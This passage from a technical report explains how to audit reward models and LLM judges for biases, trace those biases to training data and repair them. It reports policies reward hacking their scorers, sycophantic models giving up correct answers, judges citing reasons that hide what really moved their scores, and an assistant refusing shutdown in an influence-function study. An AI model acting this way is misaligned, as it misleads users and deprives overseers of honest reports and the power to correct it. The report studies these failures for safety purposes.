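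A queried judge comes without a label set, but an auditor can make one by having the judge choose between the answers in a few thousand pairs, then apply the same three steps to those choices. This also works when the auditor can reach the judge only through an interface. The results describe the judge's own behaviour, whereas a description of human labels may miss what the fitted reward model does, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

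### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test changes one feature of an answer and checks whether the score changes. The difficulty is that a language model asked to add jargon may also fix a clumsy sentence, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. They calculated two rates:

skew = share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature

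miscalibration = share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority disagree

A scorer can have the same skew as a group of people and still disagree with them on every question. If both prefer the list half the time, but on opposite questions, their miscalibration is 100 percent.

The team ran the test on three queried judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and the four trained reward models. The judges preferred the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50 percent and the reward models were close to that rate. The judges' preferences also differed from people's on length and vagueness, but the reward models had faults of their own, such as favoring jargon.

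This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of scorer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the reward model. The judges were different models from the ones the reward models were built on. They also saw both answers side by side, while the reward models scored each answer alone. GPT-4o also wrote the original answers.

Testing with counterfactual pairs requires only answers and their scores, so it works on any judge. The auditor should use the scoring prompt from training, because a judge may behave differently when it compares answers than when it grades them.

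### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose the features as well as test them. One model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests what the high-scoring ones have in common. Others rewrite answers with and without each suggested feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human judgment, prefers the version without it. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising candidates, and the cycle repeats.

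The team searched Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, for biases on 20 topics. Of the 17 final candidates, 10 also appeared with new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search that found it started from a typo in one sampled answer. Typos lowered the reward, but a variation on the idea led to doubled words, then to extra spaces. In another test, adding invented details about fictitious events raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with them in only 16 percent of pairs.

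Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward to check what the search might miss. The model that proposes features found them most reliably when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others didn't. It can't propose a feature that never appears in the samples, though later variations may reach one. Flaws in a judge that the sampled answers don't trigger are therefore hard to find this way.

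Because the search uses Claude as the standard, it will also miss any bad preference that Claude shares with the scorer. And not everything on the list is clearly a fault. One of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting that a person distressed by a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a model to explain why one answer outscored another. They test each explanation in both directions:

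- Add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer. Its reward should rise.
- Remove the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. Its reward should fall.

The explainer then trains on its own successes and failures. On one reward model, 48.4 percent of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's. So about half of the trained explainer's explanations were still wrong or at least unconfirmed.

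The team drew six candidate mechanisms for reward hacking from 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty can both make an answer sound expert, although they look like opposites. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest what to test next, but too few to show how common or strong each preference is.

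Both methods should also work on a queried judge, since they use only its inputs and outputs, but both studies tested only trained reward models. Cost would be a problem with a commercial judge, because testing each candidate takes many queries. If a judge returns only whole-number grades, they may also be too coarse to show the effect of a small edit.

### Looking inside the scorer

An auditor with access to the weights can look for a feature in the scorer's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from a list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They train an encoder on the activations for preferred and rejected answers and reserve one coordinate for each attribute. They use word counts to train the length coordinate and answers rewritten to be longer or shorter to fix its direction.

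On a new dataset, one measure of an attribute's influence is

influence = |covariance(reward, coordinate for the attribute)|

and another is how much the scores would change if the reward depended less on that attribute. Neither requires knowing which answers are better. A large covariance is only a warning, since longer answers may earn higher rewards because they contain more useful detail. The method also can't find an attribute that is missing from its list.

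An auditor can also read the activations of a judge with public weights, but the judge has no layer that outputs a reward directly. The auditor could still compare the coordinates with the judge's grades, but the second measure would need a new design. Neither is possible if the auditor can only access the judge through an interface.

An interface that withholds the probabilities a model assigns to a given text also prevents a test of whether the reward favours that model's style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test for the styles of ten public language models in *One Bias After Another*. For each model, they measured how much more predictable an answer was to it than to the others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The researchers could not run the test for OpenAI's or Anthropic's styles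 because they lacked those probabilities.

### One recipe, different base models

Fein and colleagues also compared reward models from the Skywork-V2 series, which share a training pipeline but have different base models. A reward model from another developer, the Allen Institute for AI, provides a useful contrast because it has the same Llama base model as one of the Skywork models.

| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Match between confidence and correctness |
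|---|---|---|
| Skywork on Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Allen Institute on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The middle column covers questions that each reward model gets right when the user makes no suggestion. The last column is the correlation between the confidence label the model favours (low, medium or high) and whether it ranks the correct answer first, so higher is better.

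Changing the base model moved the sycophancy rate by 7 points, while changing the recipe moved it by 27. Changing the base model had the larger effect on confidence. With only one reward model of each kind, chance variation in training could explain some of these differences.

An auditor can't repeat this comparison with a commercial judge, because only its maker can train a different base model with the same recipe. An auditor can give judges from several companies the same scoring prompt to see whether their scores differ, but can't isolate the cause because the judges themselves differ in almost every way.

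### What a judge's explanations reveal

People often argue that a queried judge is easier to audit because, unlike a trained reward model, it can explain its scores, but this holds only if the explanation describes what affected the score. In Lee and colleagues' method, the judge writes no reasoning before its score. An explanation requested afterwards is generated separately and may have little to do with how the model produced the score.

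Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached an invented label to each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels. The answers stayed the same, so a consistent shift towards one label had to come from the label. The team also counted how often the judges mentioned the label when giving their reasons.

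On the factual questions, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer marked 2025, but dates never appeared in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts moved by 71 points, and dates never appeared in its reasons either. Dates did appear in 46 percent of Gemma 3 27B's reasons on the factual questions and in 57 percent of Qwen3-235B's. On the creative texts, those figures fell to 0 and 5 percent, although the dates still moved both judges' choices by about 30 points. Labels for the source of an answer, such as "human" or "expert", almost never appeared in any judge's reasons.

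An earlier study using similar labels, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that the judges never mentioned the labels. They instead gave reasons an auditor would hope to see, such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

These results come mostly from older models. Marioriyad and colleagues also had the judges give their choice before their reason, so the judges probably wrote their reasons after deciding. A judge that reasons first may reveal more. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, for example, showed how a policy's invented rules had fooled it. But if a judge's reasoning leaves out a feature, an auditor can't conclude that the feature had no influence.

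*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes checking for "cue invariance", meaning that the judge's ranking and explanation both stay the same when someone changes a label but not the texts. A judge that ignores labels could still give false reasons about the texts, for example by praising an answer's clarity when its length raised the score. An auditor could check for this by applying the add-and-remove test that He and colleagues use to each stated reason.

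Human labellers' explanations are imperfect too. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of them with the features active in the same pairs, and 60.4 percent matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. Developers have the same reason to test human labels and explanations as they do to test a judge's comments.

### Testing for confident wording

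Fein and colleagues tested five trained reward models for a preference for confident wording by adding a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6 percent.

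To compare a reward model with a queried judge, an auditor might take 400 factual questions and write a wrong answer to each. Wrong answers make the test clearer, since confidence is plainly a fault there. Each answer needs three versions:

- Plain: "The answer is Lyon."
- Hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Lyon."
- Padded: the plain answer after an opening as long as the hedge that expresses no doubt, such as "Thanks for asking me this question today."

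The reward model scores every version, and the judge grades each one separately with its usual training prompt. If the more confident version wins a share w of n pairs, the 95 percent error margin is about

1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

The results in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Comparison, 400 pairs each | Trained reward model | Queried judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain beats hedged | 280 pairs, 70% ± 4.5 | 260 pairs, 65% ± 4.7 |
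| Padded beats hedged | 268 pairs, 67% ± 4.6 | 204 pairs, 51% ± 4.9 |

On the first row alone, both scorers seem to favour confident answers. With length held equal, the reward model still does, but the judge's rate is indistinguishable from 50 percent, so the judge was probably favouring shorter answers.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the judge's 65 percent would be 9.3 points instead of 4.7. The auditor would need at least 600 pairs to distinguish a true preference of 54 percent from an even split. The auditor should also try several hedges, in case a scorer penalizes one particular phrase rather than hedging in general, but three hedges on 400 questions are not 1,200 independent pairs.

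If the judge's interface returns only whole-number grades, many pairs will tie. Counting a tie as half a win keeps the rate meaningful, though it can hide a small preference that the grade probabilities would show.

The win rate also doesn't show how large the preference is. To measure that, the auditor can divide the average score gap by the standard deviation of the scorer's scores for the policy's ordinary answers to the same question. This puts both scorers on a common scale. The ordinary answers also show how often the policy hedges.

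## Tracing a bias to its source and repairing it

Suppose an audit confirms that a scorer gives wrong answers higher scores when they are stated plainly than when they are hedged. A part of the training data caused this bias if the bias would be weaker without that part. The direct test is to change the data, retrain the scorer and repeat the audit. Teams can often afford to do this for preference labels, but hardly anyone can for pretraining text.

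### Deleting and relabelling

Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair hedges, and pick the plain answer in 600 of them. If a reward model learns only a bonus for plain wording from these pairs, that bonus is log(600 / 400), or 0.405, under the Bradley-Terry formula. The team doubts 100 of the 600 labels because they came from a batch with unusual instructions.

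| Change to the labels | Plain wins | Hedged wins | Fitted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0.405 |
| Delete 100 random pairs | about 540 | about 360 | about 0.405 |
| Delete the 100 suspect pairs | 500 | 400 | 0.223 |
| Reverse the 100 suspect labels | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Random deletion is the control, since any change in the amount of data can alter a model slightly. Reversing a label has a larger effect than deleting it because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. Reversal also requires knowing that the opposite label is right, while suspecting that a label is wrong is enough reason to delete it.

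The experiment with 25 reward models showed that real reward models also vary with the random seed, so each row would need several training runs. If the bonus reliably drops, the batch contributed to the bias. The test doesn't show whether the instructions, the labellers or the choice of prompts was responsible.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Testing 30,000 labels one at a time would take 30,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the results from a single trained model:

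influence of a pair on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

Here f is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the bonus for plain wording. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the fitted weights, and its inverse is used to convert one pair's loss gradient into a change in the weights. The influence divided by the number of pairs is the predicted rise in f from adding one more copy of the pair, or the predicted fall from removing one.

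In the example, the bonus is the only weight. H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a pair that the plain answer won has a loss gradient of −0.4. Its influence on the bonus is 0.4 / 0.24 = 1.67. Deleting 100 such pairs out of 1,000 should lower the bonus by 0.167, close to the true drop of 0.182.

The estimate works well here because the model has one weight and training has fully converged. Language models have billions of weights, and their training usually stops before it converges. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the loose connection between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

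Results on reward models are more encouraging. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made two altered versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. In one they reversed about 980 labels to favour longer answers, and in the other they reversed about 630 to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version and tried to find the reversed labels. For f, they used the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs, such as pairs in which the better answer is also concise.

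The method ranked a reversed label as more harmful than an untouched one 80 percent of the time for length bias and 71 percent of the time for sycophancy. Other ways of ranking suspect labels did so about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

The team then searched the original labels without planting anything in them. Human annotators checked the 100 labels that looked most harmful on the length test and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method makes the search for wrong labels much shorter, but a developer who deleted every flagged label would lose nearly as many right labels as wrong ones.

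Reversing the most harmful labels and retraining improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted pairs. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the same pairs were used to choose which labels to reverse. Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but they have to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the success rate for length fell from 80 to 62 percent.

### A cause that no single pair contains

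Even access to every preference pair may not be enough to trace a bias to its source. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose training data and checkpoints from each stage of post-training are public. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with prompts such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time after DPO.

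The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no open examples of this behaviour. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6 percent of the time, so the pairs seemed to discourage sycophancy. Using an attribution method that compares the model's internal activations with each pair, Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, but sycophancy did not go down.

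The bias came from which models had written the answers. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed.

Blank and colleagues also trained on answers from 15 combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so this result can't fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of other differences that come with size.

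The experiment used no human labels and no separate reward model, but its warning applies to both. Reading and filtering the pairs had not revealed the cause, but a record of who wrote each answer did. Many preference datasets contain answers from several models, and a developer who discards the models' names may lose the best evidence of where a bias came from.

### Pretraining text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Data used after pretraining and a short middle stage makes up 1.6 billion of those tokens, about 0.03 percent.

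Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to process 100,000 preference pairs. At that speed, 3.2 billion documents would take one machine about 40 years, or 1,000 machines about two weeks. It would probably take longer in practice, because their calculation covered only a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. A large laboratory could pay for this. Checking the result is much harder, because each deletion test requires another pretraining run, plus runs for the controls.

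*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of its test cases was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential text they found was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing".

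These results suggest where a behaviour might come from, but they can't confirm it. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and did not cover fine-tuning. They acknowledge that influence estimates for neural networks are a poor match for the results of actual retraining. They also found that influence was spread across many sequences, so deleting the most influential few would probably change little.

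Small retraining experiments support that expectation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

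Coalson and colleagues had more success with single tokens. Suppressing about 2 percent of tokens during pretraining cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion parameters. Most of a toxic document is ordinary text, so a score for the whole document mixes the harmful part with everything else. *GRASP* (2026) works with larger units instead. It criticizes scores for individual documents and predicts the effect of changing whole subsets. Matlin and colleagues add that a change to the data can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

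Tracing a bias in an open model may not show an auditor where the same bias comes from in a closed one. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of harmful advice, which led the models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. OLMo 3 7B did so 45 percent of the time after training on harmful career advice. Removing the fifth of the examples estimated to be most influential lowered this to 40 percent, while removing a random fifth hardly changed it. The estimates were therefore informative, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, and influence scores from one model worked less well on another.

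### Later training stages

Most judges have also been through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it wrote itself. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether a planted behaviour could be traced to the answers that caused it at this stage. A small model received a bonus for answering one nonsense word with another, so those answers were on record.

In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without those answers weakened the behaviour in all three runs, and removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The gradient-based estimates did much worse. In two of three runs, they picked out the right training steps no better than a ranking by the size of each update, which ignores the behaviour, even though they appeared to find those steps at more than four times the chance rate. Estimates for individual answers changed from run to run.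 A signal for single tokens did hold up in all three runs, which fits the result on toxic text.

Comparing models avoids some of these problems. Christian and colleagues were able to trace a leaning toward certain values to the pretrained models this way, but not to any particular documents. Even comparing models pretrained on deliberately different texts would show only the effect of a whole body of text, and researchers would still have to divide it up to find the part responsible.

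### Matching outputs to open text

OLMoTrace takes a more modest approach, finding the longest passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It keeps those with the rarest words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The search covers data from pretraining and all later stages, so it can show, for example, that a line of arithmetic appeared in the post-training data.

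Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. A model might have produced the same sentence without the matching document, and a document can shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it. Small edits also make the source harder to identify. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables, longer passages broke up into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

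The system is of little help with a queried judge because the judge outputs a grade, and searching 4.6 trillion tokens for "7" would not explain why the judge gave that grade. An auditor could search for the judge's written reasons instead, but those often leave out what influenced the score. Also, only someone with the full training data can build the index.

### What EU summaries disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its purpose as "a common minimal baseline" of public information. The six-page template covers general information about the model, its data sources (public and private datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data) and some aspects of data processing, such as the removal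 of illegal content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights, and the law requires it to be broad rather than technically detailed. An auditor could learn from it that a judge's maker used synthetic data or users' conversations, which would be a useful lead. But it would not include the documents or preference labels that the tests above require.

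The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. Older models have until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major provider. Their count predates enforcement, so more may have appeared since.

### One bias in two setups

Suppose a trained reward model and a queried judge both prefer a plain wrong answer to a hedged one in 67 percent of pairs, with length held equal. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer of the reward model collected its own labels and can proceed as follows:

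1. It counts the labels. When only one answer hedges, labellers picked the plain one 60 percent of the time.
2. It checks the records. Much of the excess comes from one batch, with instructions that asked for "direct" answers.
3. It retrains without that batch, several times. The rate falls to 58 percent, while removing random batches of the same size leaves it at 67. The batch is therefore one cause.
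4. It fits the remaining labels to a different base model, and the rate falls to 52 percent. Much of what was left depended on the first base model. The trail ends here, because the developer has no access to that model's pretraining text.

The developer that queries a commercial judge can move faster at first:

1. It deletes the word "authoritative" from the scoring prompt and has the judge grade the same answers again. The rate falls from 67 to 62 percent, so the wording is one cause.
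2. It gives the new prompt to another company's judge, which prefers the plain answer 52 percent of the time. The remaining preference belongs to the first judge.
3. It asks what in the judge's training could be responsible. The trail ends here, with pretraining text, example answers and preference labels all still possible.

The developer using the judge needed no training runs, but it can't separate the effect of old preference labels from that of pretraining. To go further, it would need the judge's maker to have published its training data and checkpoints. It could then audit the checkpoint from each stage, find the stage where the preference appears and examine that stage's data, as Blank and colleagues did with OLMo 3.

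### If the labels are private too

Outsiders can rarely trace a reward model's bias to its source, because companies seldom publish their preference labels and the labellers are usually anonymous. Only OpenAI, for example, was in a position to connect GPT-4o's flattery to user ratings. Outsiders may even be worse off with a private reward model than with a public judge, since anyone can send the judge test answers.

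Public labels don't always solve the problem either. A developer who downloads a pooled collection such as Skywork may not know which instructions the original labellers received. If a language model supplied the labels, the developer can trace a bias only as far as that model, as with a queried judge.

The objection is weaker when applied to the developer. A developer can trace a bias to a batch without anyone's name if it has a stable code for each labeller, the instructions that applied on the day, and a note of who or what wrote each answer. If it collects its own labels, it can keep all this and show it to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. But a developer that queries a commercial judge can't show an auditor the judge's training data. So the reward model has an advantage only for teams that gathered their own labels and kept good records, and the public benefits only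 if someone independent can see those records.

### Choosing a repair

Repairing a bias doesn't always require knowing its source. A team can replace a judge without ever learning why it favoured confident answers.

| Repair | Works on | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or relabel pairs | Reward model | Needs retraining, and misses causes in the base model or spread over the whole dataset |
| Add preference data | Reward model | May narrow a base model's leaning, but new labels can add biases |
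| Rewrite the scoring prompt | Queried judge | Quick to try, but may not change what the judge accepts |
| Replace the judge | Queried judge | Brings a new judge's unknown biases and keeps any that both judges share |
| Retrain the judge on known failures | Queried judge | Covers known failures best, and makes the judge a trained scorer |
| Subtract the bias from the score | Either | Can shift the policy towards another bias |

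Rewriting the prompt is the easiest repair to make and to reverse. It is worth trying first when the audit points to particular wording. It is less promising when the judge fails to detect something, as when gpt-oss-120b kept accepting invented rules despite rewritten prompts.

### Correcting one bias can feed another

Subtracting a bias from the score is tempting because it needs no new labels or judge. If long answers score too well, the developer charges a fee for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what a policy does in response. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model, using

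reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

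The correction worked on length, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization moving from one bias to another, which they call reward bias substitution. The experiment doesn't fully establish that mechanism. Hedges use up tokens, so at the strongest setting, dropping a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. Very short answers may also leave out useful working. Either way, the repair for length damaged something else, which the developer would have to look for.

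The team also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. They kept the reward, the correction, the true quality and the audit data the same and varied only where the policy started. Depending on the starting point, the correction succeeded without side effects, succeeded with one, shifted the policy to another bias, or went too far and lowered quality. Any score computed from the audit data would be the same in all four cases. The starting point matters because, in the formula for the ideal policy, the reward multiplies the starting probabilities. For example, rewarding brevity also makes a policy blunter if its short answers are mostly blunt, but it need not if they hedge as often as its long ones.

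Published corrections can replace one bias with another. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the old one. The team also surveyed 30 works on bias correction, and none had reported enough to show that a bias was removed rather than replaced.

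The theory covers any numerical reward, including a judge's grades, but the training experiment used one policy and one trained reward model. The closest evidence for queried judges comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that blocking one exploit can lead the policy to another.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair by optimizing against the corrected reward, either with best-of-n or with a short training run, from at least two different starting policies. The team should then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the answers. The same test makes sense after changing the prompt or the judge, although it takes far longer than editing a sentence. It can still miss a shift towards a feature that nobody measured.
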